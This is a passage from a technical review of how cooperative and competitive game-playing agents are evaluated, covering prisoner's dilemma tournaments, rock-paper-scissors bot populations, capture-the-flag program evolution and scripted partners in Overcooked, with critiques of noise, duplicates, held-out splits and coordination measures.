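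In an earlier version of the analysis, *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, Glynatsi and Knight (2020) ranked the strategies over all noise levels. They drew the chance of a flipped move from the whole range between 0 and 1, which distorted the ranking. At 50% noise every strategy plays at random, and above 50% its moves are flipped more often than not. Heavy noise therefore turns strategies coded to cooperate often into frequent defectors. For example, one strategy in the library repeats a cycle of five cooperations and one defection, so at 90% noise it cooperates only 5/6 × 10% + 1/6 × 90%, or about 23%, of the time. It came eighth in the noisy ranking. Two other strategies coded to cooperate often, which wait for a second defection before retaliating, came third and fourth.

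When Glynatsi and Knight kept only the 5,661 tournaments with noise below 50%, none of the previous top 15 strategies remained in the top 15. The list changed almost completely again when the 2024 analysis kept only the roughly 1,150 tournaments with noise of at most 10%. For example, the 2020 paper concluded that DBS ranked highly only without noise, although its inventors had designed it for noise. In the 2024 ranking, DBS comes first among the noisy tournaments with a median of 0. The 2024 paper concludes from this that DBS won every noisy tournament it entered, but a median of 0 shows only that it won at least half.

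The random endings caused a similar problem. If each round has a 50% chance of being the last, the average match lasts two rounds, and defection is hard to punish. The strategy Always Defect came second in the 2020 ranking for random endings. After the researchers capped the chance at 10%, so that matches averaged at least ten rounds, a trained state machine came first.

The table shows how some strategies placed in the 2024 rankings, which limit both noise and the chance of ending to 10%. A dash means the strategy was outside the top 15. The last column is the least reliable because it is based on only 117 tournaments.

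| Strategy | Fixed length | Noise | Random ending | Noise and random ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State machine, 16 states, trained with noise | 4th | 2nd | 2nd | 4th |
| Hidden Markov model, 5 states | 1st | 9th | 4th | – |
| State machine, 16 states | 2nd | 14th | 1st | – |
| Lookup table, 64 rows | 3rd | – | 5th | – |
| DBS | 13th | 1st | – | – |
| Spiteful tit for tat | – | 8th | 6th | 6th |
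| Grim trigger | – | – | 10th | 8th |

Spiteful tit for tat plays tit for tat until the opponent defects twice in a row, and then defects forever. The 16-state machine trained with noise is the only strategy in all four lists. Glynatsi and colleagues compare this to the machine learning finding that adding noise to training data makes models more robust. They conclude that no strategy does well in every kind of tournament.

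The trained strategies did well with random rosters, but the rosters came from the same library that Harper and colleagues had used for training. Glynatsi and colleagues say they expected these strategies to do well in the fixed-length tournaments for this reason. Their study shows that the strategies can cope with different mixtures of mostly familiar opponents, but it gives much less evidence about how they would do against new kinds of opponents.

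Two strategies near the bottom of the fixed-length top 15, BackStabber and DoubleCrosser, use the number of rounds to defect in the last two. The probing program uses the same information when it defects in round 10. Harper and colleagues had excluded such strategies, so the two studies also differ in whether a strategy could use the number of rounds.

Glynatsi and colleagues found that in most kinds of tournament, the winner cooperated about as often as the average player in the same tournament. A high-scoring agent's cooperation rate therefore partly reflects the partners the evaluator chose.

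### Duplicate strategies

While inspecting their results, Glynatsi and Knight discovered that two strategies in the library, EasyGo and Fool Me Forever, are identical. Both defect until the opponent defects, then cooperate for the rest of the match. Slow Tit For Two Tats also turned out to be identical to Tit For 2 Tats, and the library's developers removed it in a later release.

The duplicates provide a check on the rankings, because the scores of two copies of one strategy can differ only by luck, including which random rosters each copy joined. EasyGo and Fool Me Forever have medians of 0.0710 and 0.0708 in the 2020 ranking for random endings, and the other pair has medians of 0.2096 and 0.2062 in the noisy ranking. Small differences between neighbouring strategies in these rankings therefore mean little.

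Duplicates cause more trouble inside a roster, where they count one kind of partner twice. In the ten-round example, adding a second grim trigger turned a narrow win into a clear loss. Harper and colleagues' field of 176 lists both members of each pair, so it probably had at most 174 distinct strategies. It also includes five versions of a generous tit for tat and five random players that differ only in how often they cooperate. Adding variants like these also gives their type of behaviour more weight in the average, whether or not the evaluator intended it.

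### Entries that recognised one another

A participant who can submit many entries can change the roster directly. According to the organisers' book, *The iterated prisoners’ dilemma*, the first of two competitions marking the 20th anniversary of Axelrod's work was held in July 2004. Each participant could submit several strategies. Glynatsi and Knight report that a University of Southampton team submitted 60 of the more than 220 entries and took the top three places.

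*Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007) explains the Southampton team's method. Each Southampton entry began every match with a sequence of moves that the team had agreed in advance. When an entry saw the right sequence from its opponent, it treated the opponent as a teammate, and the two colluded to raise the score of one of them. With the usual payoffs, this works best when the favoured entry defects while its teammate cooperates, so that the favoured entry gets 5 points a round instead of the 3 for mutual cooperation, and the teammate gets nothing.

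If 59 helpers in a field of 223 all served one entry, that entry's average score over its 222 opponents would rise by up to 2 × 59 / 222, or about 0.53 points a round. That is more than five times the gap between Harper and colleagues' best trained strategy and the best hand-designed one.

The competition was noisy, so a flipped move could spoil the opening sequence and prevent two teammates from recognising each other. *Error-Correcting Codes for Team Coordination within a Noisy Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma Tournament*, the team's chapter on the problem by Rogers, Dash and colleagues, borrows error-correcting codes from communications engineering. These codes add extra signals so that the receiver can still recover a message when some of them arrive wrong. The simplest repeats each signal three times and goes by the majority. If noise flips 5% of moves, the majority is wrong only 0.7% of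 the time. The repetition makes the opening longer, which leaves fewer rounds for collusion. A short sequence is easier to match by chance, and a strategy that chooses each move by coin flip will reproduce any given five-move sequence in one match out of 32.

In the University of Southampton's *Prisoner's Dilemma Competition won by ECS team*, team member Nick Jennings said that the team's solution beats tit for tat. Critics replied that it broke the spirit of the game, in which the two prisoners cannot communicate. Both points are fair, but the result is weak evidence of how a Southampton entry would do without its teammates, because it would use the opening rounds of every match to send a signal that no opponent could answer.

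Harper and colleagues barred players from identifying opponents by name or label, but players could still recognize opponents by their moves. In a separate experiment, they trained strategies to take over a population in which high scorers multiply and replace others, so a successful strategy increasingly meets copies of itself. Two of the resulting strategies developed a handshake, an opening sequence of moves that identifies a copy, without anyone programming it. Both ranked in the top 15 of the main tournament by matches won, but neither ranked in the top 15 by points scored. Agents trained in self-play have the same reason to develop a private signal.

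## Performance against bots held out of training

The strategies trained on the Axelrod library met mostly familiar opponents in their tournaments, so their results don't show how well they would do against new ones. Researchers have directly measured the gap between performance against familiar and new opponents in two competitive games, rock-paper-scissors and simulated capture-the-flag. Both benchmarks measure winning, and a player that wins these games may or may not cooperate in other settings.

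Tests of cooperation can use the same method of training with some bots, testing with others, and comparing the results, but they need a different score. Points are a poor measure of cooperativeness, as the ten-round matches against always cooperate and always defect showed.

### Forty-three rock-paper-scissors bots

In the early 2000s Darse Billings ran two programming competitions for repeated rock-paper-scissors. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) turned 43 of the programs into a public test population. Of these, 25 are competition entries and 18 are simpler bots from the first competition. A match lasts 1,000 throws, each scored 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie.

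A player who picks rock, paper or scissors at random with equal chances breaks even on average against any opponent. To do better, a player has to predict the opponent's moves, but acting on predictions gives its own moves a pattern that others can exploit. One of the simple bots plays rock 20% of the time, paper 20% and scissors 60%. A player who always plays rock against it wins 60% of throws and loses 20%, for an average of 400 points a match. Another bot plays whatever would have beaten its opponent's last move. An opponent who cycles through rock, scissors and paper beats it on every throw after the first.

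The strongest bots predict the opponent's move in several ways at once. Iocainebot, which won the first competition, has a set of predictors and derives six strategies from each. For example, one strategy counters the predicted move, and another counters an opponent who expects this. Iocainebot then plays the strategy that would have done best so far. Greenberg, which won the second competition, extends Iocainebot with more predictors.

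### Average and worst-case scores

A player's average score over a roster is the mean of its scores against each bot, and its worst-case score is the lowest of those scores. Lanctot and colleagues use one measure of each kind. Population return is the player's average points per match against a bot drawn at random from the 43 bots. Within-population exploitability is the most points that any bot wins from the player on average, which is the worst-case score with its sign reversed. Subtracting exploitability from return gives an aggregate score.

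| Bot | Population return | Within-population exploitability | Aggregate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288.2 | 3.6 | 284.5 |
| Iocainebot | 255.0 | 5.0 | 250.0 |
| Russrocker4 | 172.3 | 529.8 | −357.4 |
| Random player | 0.2 | 1.2 | −1.0 |
| Always rock | −610.1 | 1,000.0 | −1,610.1 |

Russrocker4 has the eighth-highest return of the 43, but it loses about 530 points a match to one bot. It ranks 29th by aggregate score, well below the random player in 17th place.

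A worst-case score reveals only weaknesses that bots in the roster can exploit. Lanctot and colleagues also trained eight learning agents against each bot and recorded the most that any agent won. By this measure, the bots' average exploitability was 420, compared with 316 when the only exploiters were the other bots. Worst-case scores are also sensitive to luck. No strategy can exploit uniformly random play, but its measured exploitability was 9.3 in one of the paper's experiments, because the largest of 43 noisy averages is nearly always above zero.

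*AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) reports a worst-case score for the strategy game StarCraft II and calls it robustness. Each agent plays the same seven opponents: a scripted bot built into the game and six trained agents. The paper's formula defines robustness as one minus the lowest win rate, but its results (100% for the strongest agent and 3% for the built-in bot) make sense only if robustness is the lowest win rate itself.

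The three best reference agents beat the scripted bot in 98%, 97% and 95% of games. Their robustness scores, which measure worst-case performance, are 43%, 43% and 50%, so the agent with the lowest win rate against the scripted bot is the most robust. It also has the highest Elo rating, which estimates overall strength from results against all seven opponents.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a worst-case score in points would be a misleading measure of cooperativeness. If the roster includes a bot that always defects, no player can average more than 1 point a round against it, and only a player who also defects every round gets that much. A better worst-case measure would be the lowest cooperation rate with any partner that returns cooperation.

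### Training on 33 bots and testing on ten

Lanctot and colleagues trained a neural network with memory using IMPALA, a reinforcement learning algorithm. When they trained and tested it on all 43 bots, it earned about 220 points a match. For cross-validation, they trained it on 33 bots, tested it on the other ten, and repeated this with 50 different sets of ten. Against the held-out bots, it averaged 120 to 130 points, more than 40% lower.

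The remaining 120 to 130 points still show a general skill. The same algorithm never earned more than about 16 points against the population when it learned by playing a separately trained copy of itself.

A second experiment suggests that the loss comes from difficulty predicting unfamiliar bots. Lanctot and colleagues trained a network to predict the moves of 30 bots and tested it on the other 13, repeating this with ten splits. The network predicted 69% of moves correctly when both players were familiar and 56% when both were new, compared with 33% for guessing. It predicted a familiar bot almost as well against a new opponent (67%), but it was much less accurate on a new bot, even against a familiar one (58%).

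Also training the IMPALA network to identify which bot it was facing raised its held-out return by 11 to 16 points. Lanctot and colleagues' best agent, PopRL, combines this task with training against a copy of itself and reaches a return of 258. However, PopRL was trained and tested on the same 43 bots, so the fair comparison is with the 220 points for bots seen in training rather than the 120 to 130 for held-out bots.

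### Why one split is not enough

Some bots give up far more points than others, so the result of a single split depends heavily on which bots end up in the test set. Lanctot and colleagues tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, without any training against the bots. The model predicted the opponent's next move from the match so far, and a program played the move that beats the predicted one. Chinchilla averaged 201 points a match overall, with an average of 977 against five very predictable bots and 99 against the other 38.

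Each of these five bots included in a ten-bot test set therefore raises the average by about 88 points, nearly as much as the drop that Lanctot and colleagues measured. If the ten are drawn at random, about a quarter of test sets contain none of the five and about a third contain two or more. An evaluator who uses one split could mistake an easy test set for good generalisation. With 50 splits, each bot is in the test set about 12 times, and most of this variation averages out.

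### Capture-the-flag programs

In June 2026, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Evaluation*, compared three systems in which a language model improves a game-playing program. The game is a capture-the-flag contest at sea between teams of three. Each system starts from four hand-written strategies, asks the model to rewrite a promising program, plays the new version against a pool of opponents, and uses the results to choose which programs to rewrite next. It does this 400 times. Two of the systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, keep the same opponents throughout. Li and colleagues' own system, FAMOU, differs in three ways:

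- *Co-evolution.* When a program becomes the new best, FAMOU adds it to the opponent pool, so later programs have to beat it too.
- *Weakness pressure.* FAMOU doubles the weight of the opponent that the best program beats least often and reduces the others. With five equally weighted opponents, the hardest would go from 20% of the score to 40%, and the rest would fall to 15% each.
- *Deep evaluation.* FAMOU confirms its best programs with 20 games against each opponent instead of three. In preliminary experiments, scores from three games had almost no correlation with scores from 20 to 40 games (0.11).

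Li and colleagues tested the final programs against five opponents seen in training and five unseen ones, with 20 games against each opponent and three runs of each system. The table gives average win rates with two language models. Three of the win rates against seen opponents are calculated from the overall and unseen rates.

| System | Language model | Seen | Unseen | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
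| FAMOU | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.743 | 0.617 | 0.126 |
| ShinkaEvolve | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.780 | 0.342 | 0.438 |
| OpenEvolve | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.688 | 0.312 | 0.376 |
| FAMOU | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.776 | 0.530 | 0.246 |
| ShinkaEvolve | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.523 | 0.335 | 0.188 |
| OpenEvolve | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.452 | 0.262 | 0.190 |

With DeepSeek, ShinkaEvolve looks like the best system against the seen opponents but wins only about a third of its games against the unseen ones. FAMOU does slightly worse against the seen opponents and far better against the unseen ones. With Gemini, FAMOU has the largest drop of the three systems from seen to unseen opponents, but it still has the highest win rate against the unseen ones. Evaluators should report the unseen score alongside the drop, because a small drop can mean that a program was also weak against the seen opponents.

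The results don't establish which of the three changes helped. Li and colleagues removed them one at a time, but ran each of these versions only once. Removing deep evaluation had the largest effect, lowering a combined score for winning and margin from 0.521 to 0.385. Removing co-evolution lowered it to 0.450, a drop smaller than the typical variation between FAMOU's full runs with the same language model. FAMOU also used more computation than its rivals, since the comparison fixed the number of iterations rather than the amount of computation.

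The study also holds out the same five opponents every time, so the performance drops combine overfitting with any difference in difficulty between the held-out and training opponents. Rotating which opponents were held out would have averaged out that difference. Li and colleagues separately tested the program in the competition they built it for, where it finished first in the round-robin on real hardware and third in simulation.

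### Related bots on both sides of the split

A held-out bot is a weak test if it closely resembles one from training. In *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games*, Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play MicroRTS, a small strategy game, and tested them against 12 opponents, six of them held out. Training included scripts that rush the enemy with workers or light units, and the held-out set included scripts that rush with ranged or heavy units. Their baseline agent won every decided game against both held-out rush scripts. It won 54.5% against a stronger held-out bot and 1% against the strongest, an agent that was also trained by reinforcement learning.

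The baseline's win rate averaged 75% across the six held-out opponents, or 63% without the two rush scripts, and its lowest was 1%. Leenders and colleagues' new agent, which learned to follow strategic commands, raised the two low rates to 97% and 34%. They trained each agent only once, so another training run might give different figures, and they tested on a single map.

The other two benchmarks have similar overlaps. In capture-the-flag, both the seen and the held-out sets include bots that assign roles by auction or steer around opponents using simulated vortices. The descriptions of four seen opponents also match the four strategies from which the evolved programs started. In rock-paper-scissors, Greenberg builds on Iocainebot, and Marble and Granite have almost the same return (148.7 and 149.3) and exploitability (241.0 and 241.8), which suggests that they share code. If Marble is in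 a random test set of ten, there is a 79% chance (33 in 42) that Granite is in training. The 120 to 130 points may therefore overstate how well the network would do against bots unlike those it trained against.

Evaluators can avoid this by grouping bots that share an author, code or a central idea into families and keeping each family on one side of the split. They can then draw the test families at random many times and report each bot's result along with the average and the worst case. With few families, the results will vary more between splits, but this variation reflects real uncertainty about new partners.

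Bots used for tuning should also be kept out of the final test. Mathieu and colleagues chose their training settings mainly by win rate against the built-in StarCraft bot, which is also one of the seven opponents in the final test. The 95% to 98% win rates against it are therefore less informative than results against an opponent not used for tuning.

### Bots that a language model may already know

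Holding a bot out of training doesn't guarantee that a language model has never encountered it. In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write rock-paper-scissors programs, each meant to beat a mixture of the earlier ones, and tested them on the same 43 bots, none of which were used in the training. The best program averaged 238 points, between the second- and third-place bots.

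In one variant, Gemini received no information about its opponents. Its programs still averaged 135 points, though their exploitability was 614. Hennes and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini's training data probably included strategies for the game, but argue that it still had to work out responses to the particular opponents in its prompt. The 135 points suggest that much of the programs' performance came from prior knowledge. Some of that knowledge could come from the bots' code, which has been public for two decades.

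Evaluators can write new bots and keep them private until the test. However, other researchers can't read the bots or rerun the evaluation until the evaluators publish them, and the published bots may then end up in the next language model's training data.

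## Scripted cooks in Overcooked

A scripted partner in Overcooked has to be useful, which is harder to write down as rules than beating an opponent at rock-paper-scissors. The research version of the game, which Carroll and colleagues introduced in 2019, puts two cooks in a small kitchen laid out as a grid. At each time step, a cook moves one cell, stays still, or interacts with whatever it is facing. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each soup usually earns the team 20 points. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* reports that over 700 papers use the game to study cooperation with new partners.

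One soup takes nine interactions: three to pick up onions, three to put them in the pot, and one each to take a dish, fill it and serve it. In most of the standard kitchens either cook can do any of these, so the cooks have to divide the work without talking. They also have to keep out of each other's way, because neither moves if both try to enter the same cell at once (*On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, 2024). Even a simple scripted cook is therefore more complex than tit for tat, which only has to remember one move. The cook has to choose a job, find a route to it, arrive at a useful time and cope with someone standing in the way.

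### One scripted cook, step by step

Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, describe a cook that follows hand-written planning rules. Suppose the pot holds two onions and the other cook is carrying a dish. At every time step, the scripted cook goes through these steps:

1. It lists the jobs that need doing, such as putting an onion in the pot or delivering a soup.
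2. It chooses one. Its settings control how many jobs ahead it looks, whether it takes its partner into account, whether it guesses the partner's current job from the partner's moves, and whether it sticks to its previous plan. With the partner already carrying a dish, a cook that takes this into account goes for the third onion.
3. It picks a move towards that job. Other settings control whether its route allows for the partner and how readily it complies when the two are in conflict.
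4. With some probability it does nothing or makes a poor or random move instead, and it may pause to "think" after finishing a job. These lapses imitate the slowness and mistakes of human players.
5. If it has been stuck in the same situation for some time, it moves at random until it is free.

The cook has no memory except what it uses to check whether it is stuck. Researchers can set its parameters by hand or fit them to records of human games.

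The last step matters because of the collision rule. One of Knott and colleagues' kitchens has a corridor that only one cook can pass through at a time, and two cooks would be stuck there for the rest of the game if neither gave way. Random moves solve this, but they also make the test easier, because a tested agent that never gives way will still get through when the script eventually steps aside.

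### Unit tests for partners

Knott and colleagues used such cooks as part of a wider attempt to find failures that average scores hide. They had first tried testing agents with people, but players varied so much that only a huge sample would have given a clear signal. They turned to unit tests, like those that check each strategy in the Axelrod library. Each of their tests sets up a moment in a game where the sensible response is obvious and checks whether the agent gives it within a time limit. There are ten kinds of test, in three groups:

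- *Odd situations.* Someone has left a finished soup on a counter, or a dish or onion that the agent needs. The agent is holding the wrong object or standing in an unlikely place, or an unusual number of objects are on the counters. The right response does not depend on who the partner is.
- *Awkward partners.* The partner blocks a dispenser, so the agent should use an object from the counter instead. Both cooks hold the same object and the partner is closer to using it, so the agent should put its own down. The agent is in the partner's path and should move.
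- *Partners that take time to recognise.* The partner stands still or moves at random, and the agent should take over its work.

The researchers wrote several versions of each test with slightly different starting positions, because learned agents can react to irrelevant details. An agent's score is the proportion of successes over 50 runs.

To check their tests, Knott and colleagues ran their planning cook with its most capable settings. It passed 86% of the tests with odd situations, 95% of those with awkward partners and 75% of those meant to require memory. None of the agents they trained with reinforcement learning scored above 65%. The cook has no memory, so its 75% suggests that some of the memory tests don't need any. For example, a cook that always does the most urgent job will take over from an idle partner without noticing that the partner is idle. The cook also scored higher partly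 because the same team wrote its rules and defined what counted as a sensible response.

The test scores and the average scores often did not change together. Starting training games from positions recorded in human play raised the test scores in almost every category. The average score was measured with 20 simulated partners, ten cloned from people and ten versions of the planning cook. With this change, it stayed the same for agents trained with cloned partners and fell for those trained with planning cooks. Training with a mixture of both kinds of partner raised the average score but not the test scores. Knott and colleagues think the average score probably rose because the 20 partners were the same mixture. This is the problem of having related bots in both training and evaluation.

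Knott and colleagues also explain why they didn't use a partner designed to make the agent fail. Such an opponent is a fair test in a competitive game, but in Overcooked it could block the serving area and keep every agent from scoring. Someone therefore has to decide which difficulties are reasonable. The team dropped situations where the right response was ambiguous, and they warn that even a perfect score would not prove an agent robust.

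### Cooks with strong preferences

Many real partners are competent but do things their own way. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether agents can adapt to such partners. It compared four training methods that each build a pool of 36 partners through self-play and then train a final agent with the whole pool.

Three of the methods, FCP, MEP and TrajDiv, fill the pool with agents that all try to get the highest game score. FCP trains several agents from different random starting points and includes earlier, weaker versions of each. MEP and TrajDiv also reward the agents for behaving differently. Yu and colleagues found a weakness in this approach in a kitchen called Distant Tomato, where onion soup and tomato soup earn the same but the tomatoes are further away. Every partner in FCP's pool learned to cook only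 onions. When the agent trained with this pool met someone who cooked tomatoes, it added onions to their half-finished soup, and mixed soups earn nothing in that kitchen.

Their own method, hidden-utility self-play (HSP), gives private goals to half of the pool. It assigns random values to events, such as 0, 10 or 20 points for taking a tomato and −10, 0 or 10 for putting an onion in a pot. It then trains two cooks together, one to maximise these private points and the other the game score. The researchers repeated this 36 times, kept the 18 cooks with private goals whose behaviour differed most, and added 18 cooks from MEP.

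To test the final agents, Yu and colleagues wrote scripts that each have one fixed habit:

- *Placement* keeps putting onions, or tomatoes, in the pots.
- *Placement and Delivery* spends half its time doing this and the other half trying to deliver soup.
- *Everywhere* keeps putting onions, or dishes, on the counters.

The scripts read the true state of the game. When a script can't do its job, for example because every pot is full, it walks to a random empty cell. The table gives the average points per game with each script and with people. The figures for people average the two starting positions.

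| Kitchen | Partner | FCP | MEP | TrajDiv | HSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | Onion Placement | 335 | 331 | 324 | 377 |
| | Onion Placement and Delivery | 298 | 299 | 290 | 300 |
| | People | 330 | 327 | 324 | 327 |
| Coordination Ring | Onion Everywhere | 109 | 124 | 117 | 121 |
| | Dish Everywhere | 94 | 100 | 107 | 115 |
| | People | 183 | 188 | 181 | 187 |
| Counter Circuit | Onion Everywhere | 64 | 89 | 82 | 108 |
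| | Dish Everywhere | 57 | 53 | 57 | 79 |
| | People | 123 | 136 | 109 | 157 |
| Distant Tomato | Tomato Placement | 16 | 20 | 23 | 278 |
| | Tomato Placement and Delivery | 178 | 180 | 165 | 235 |
| | People | 336 | 328 | 322 | 319 |
| Many Orders | Tomato Placement | 283 | 226 | 259 | 318 |
| | Tomato Placement and Delivery | 329 | 328 | 296 | 325 |
| | People | 317 | 321 | 324 | 383 |

HSP scored highest with eight of the ten scripts and within five points of the highest with the other two. An eleventh script, used only in Counter Circuit, keeps putting onions on the counter in the middle of the room. With that script, HSP scored about 148, MEP 111 and TrajDiv 109.

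### Comparing the scripts with people

The human scores come from 60 volunteers, 12 for each kitchen, over 90% of whom had never played Overcooked. Each first played freely with the four agents and ranked them by how much they helped, then played 24 games for the highest possible score. The researchers slowed the agents by adding seven idle steps before each action, because earlier players had disliked partners much faster than themselves.

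The same method scores best with scripts and with people in Counter Circuit and Many Orders. In Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, the four methods score about the same with people, and Yu and colleagues say all four reached the highest possible rewards. In their table of human scores for Asymmetric Advantages, one entry for TrajDiv and one for HSP have the same mean and spread to the last digit, which looks like a copying error.

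The scripted and human evaluations disagree on Distant Tomato. HSP scores 12 times as much as the next-best method with the scripted cook Tomato Placement, but it has the lowest average with people. The human ranking means little, since the averages differ by at most 17 points and scores typically varied by 60 to 80 points between games. Still, HSP's twelvefold lead disappeared, probably because the volunteers were trying to score as high as they could, onion soup is the best way to do that, and people can adapt to an agent that only cooks onions.

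The difference measured with the script also appeared with human partners. With people, HSP added a tomato to a partly filled tomato pot 1.41 times on average, and the other agents never did. HSP also made fewer wrong additions to such pots, 0.21 against 0.37 to 0.41. When people could play as they liked, they ranked HSP above the other three agents in every kitchen except Coordination Ring, where they preferred MEP. Tomato Placement showed how agents perform with a partner determined to cook tomatoes, but an evaluator would need human data to find out how common such partners are.

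The scripts also predicted one result with human partners better than cloned human players did. In Counter Circuit, HSP scored 107 and MEP 110 with the clones, which suggests no difference. With people, HSP led by 21 points, about one soup a game, and it had also led with both Everywhere scripts. The clones covered only a narrow range of how people play. They also worked only in kitchens without tomatoes, so in the other two kitchens the scripts were the only simulated partners Yu and colleagues tested with.

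The scripts were less reliable for ranking the other methods. TrajDiv beat FCP by 18 points with Onion Everywhere in Counter Circuit, but FCP beat TrajDiv by 14 with people. The scripts are also not fully independent of HSP's training. Yu and colleagues counted events such as pickups and deliveries to show that each script behaves differently from the partners in HSP's pool. However, those partners were trained with private goals that could reward handling tomatoes, while the FCP pool they examined contained only cooks who used onions. Tomato Placement was therefore new to both methods but much closer to HSP's training partners than to FCP's.

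### Scripts that ignore the other cook

All of these scripts can be poor partners. Onion Placement never serves a soup, even when one is ready and the other cook is busy. Dish Everywhere never puts anything in a pot. People respond to what their partner does, so critics can reasonably say that a high score with such scripts is little evidence that an agent can work well with people.

A scripted partner that never adapts makes the result easier to interpret, because any adjustment must come from the tested agent. Such partners can also expose faults that people notice. In Coordination Ring, where the route is a loop and cooks have to agree on a direction, volunteers complained most about agents blocking them. The FCP and TrajDiv agents tended to wait by a pot with a dish and would neither take a detour nor let the human past.

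The meaning of a score still depends on the script. With Onion Placement, the tested agent must do all the serving, so a score of 377 points shows that it used the time its partner saved it by filling the pots. The Everywhere scripts only supply ingredients or dishes, which the tested agent might not use, so it could earn most of its points by working alone in a cluttered kitchen.

### Measuring who relied on whom

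In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) developed a measure for this problem. They describe each action by its preconditions, the facts that must be true before a cook can do it, and its effects. Two actions by different cooks are interdependent when the effects of the earlier one are among the preconditions of the later one. For example, if one cook puts an onion on a counter and the other picks it up, the pickup is possible only because the onion was there.

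Biswas and colleagues call an interdependence constructive if it passes two further checks. The object must end up contributing to the goal, for example by going into a served soup. The exchange also can't be circular, as it would be if two players handed an onion back and forth. The giver can't later get the object back in the same state, and the receiver can't have held it in that state before.

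Agents from four methods each played with a scripted partner in Counter Circuit, a layout where a long counter separates the onions from the pots. Each cook can walk around the counter, but passing onions across it is quicker. The scripted partner put onions on the counter, and the tested agent was supposed to pick them up, fill the pots and serve the soup. All four methods, including COLE, train their agents with a pool of self-play partners. The table gives averages over 50 runs.

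| Method | Points | Constructive interdependencies | The same with full coordination | Script's offers not taken up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 36 | 0.60 | 4.4 | 89% |
| MEP | 43 | 0.83 | 6.6 | 76% |
| HSP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| FCP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The paper's text gives MEP's figure as 1.83, but both values are far below 6.6. The COLE and MEP agents earned most of their points without using the onions the script had put out for them.

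HSP's score of zero is hard to reconcile with Yu and colleagues' results. Their agent scored about 148 in the same kitchen with a script that also put onions on the middle counter, and it passed onions across that counter with people more often than any other agent did. The two teams used separately trained agents and different game settings, and Yu and colleagues' script chose its spots on the counter at random, so any of these differences could have affected the scores. Until someone runs the same agent with both scripts, neither result is good evidence about whether HSP agents can accept help. As with the two versions of Gradual, a one-line description is not enough to identify a script.

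Scores can also be a poor guide to interdependence when no scripts are involved. When each agent played with a copy of itself in Counter Circuit, COLE and HSP both scored 120, but COLE had 10.2 constructive interdependencies and HSP had 1.8. Biswas and colleagues also recruited 36 people to play with the agents. The correlation between points and constructive interdependencies was 0.81 in Forced Coordination, a kitchen where neither cook can make soup alone, but 0.19 in Counter Circuit, where the agents failed to take up 70% to 98% of the exchanges that people started.

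The measure counts only help that passes through an object, so two cooks who each look after one pot and stay out of each other's way score zero on it. Biswas and colleagues deliberately left out this kind of divided work, although it can be a sensible way to cooperate. A low count therefore shows that an agent didn't use handovers, and the points show whether this hurt the team's performance. In early experiments, Biswas and colleagues also added the measure to the reward during training. Interdependence rose and points stayed about the same, but an agent trained to produce handovers may make them when they don't help its partner.

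An easier control is to run the tested agent with a partner that stands still. If the agent scores as much with a motionless partner as with a scripted cook that fills the pots, its score with the scripted cook doesn't measure cooperation.

### The OvercookedV2 critique

*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) objects more broadly that the original game is a poor test of coordination with any partner. It argues that agents usually fail with new partners because those partners lead them into positions they have never seen, not because of a deeper disagreement about how to play.

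A guessing game illustrates the difference. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses any one of several buttons. A bulb lights up, and whether its number is odd or even reveals the animal to Bob. Any Bob who understands odd and even can play with any Alice. But a Bob trained with one Alice sees only the bulbs she uses, and fails when another Alice presses a different button. A Bob trained with an Alice who presses buttons at random gets a perfect score with every Alice.

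To test whether the same thing happens in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents separately in each of the five standard kitchens. They compared each agent's self-play score to its cross-play score with the other nine. They then trained ten more agents. Each still practised only with itself, but it began every game from a position saved from games between all pairs of these agents. The positions were collected ten times during training.

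| Kitchen | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap | Self-play, saved positions | Cross-play, saved positions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

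Two kitchens had no gap. In Forced Coordination, practising from saved positions removed nearly all of the gap, which supports Gessler and colleagues' argument well. However, 60% of the gap remained in Coordination Ring and 42% in Counter Circuit, although cross-play scores roughly doubled in both. The saved positions came from games between the same agents that later met in the test, so the agents had practised from situations that their test partners tend to create. The improvement might be smaller with partners from another source.

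In their replacement, OvercookedV2, cooks see only the area around them, a recipe may be visible to just one of them, and mistakes can lose points. Saved positions don't solve this version. In a simple kitchen where one cook can give up points to reveal the recipe to the other, agents averaged 154 points with copies of themselves and −55 with each other. With saved positions, these scores were 156 and −17.

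Researchers still use the original game. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, test in the five standard kitchens with trained partners, human players and models of human players. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* uses the same kitchens and adds 100 computer-generated ones. Methods trained in a single kitchen fail in the generated kitchens, so a good score in a standard kitchen may not carry over even to a slightly different room.

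### What scripted cooks can still diagnose

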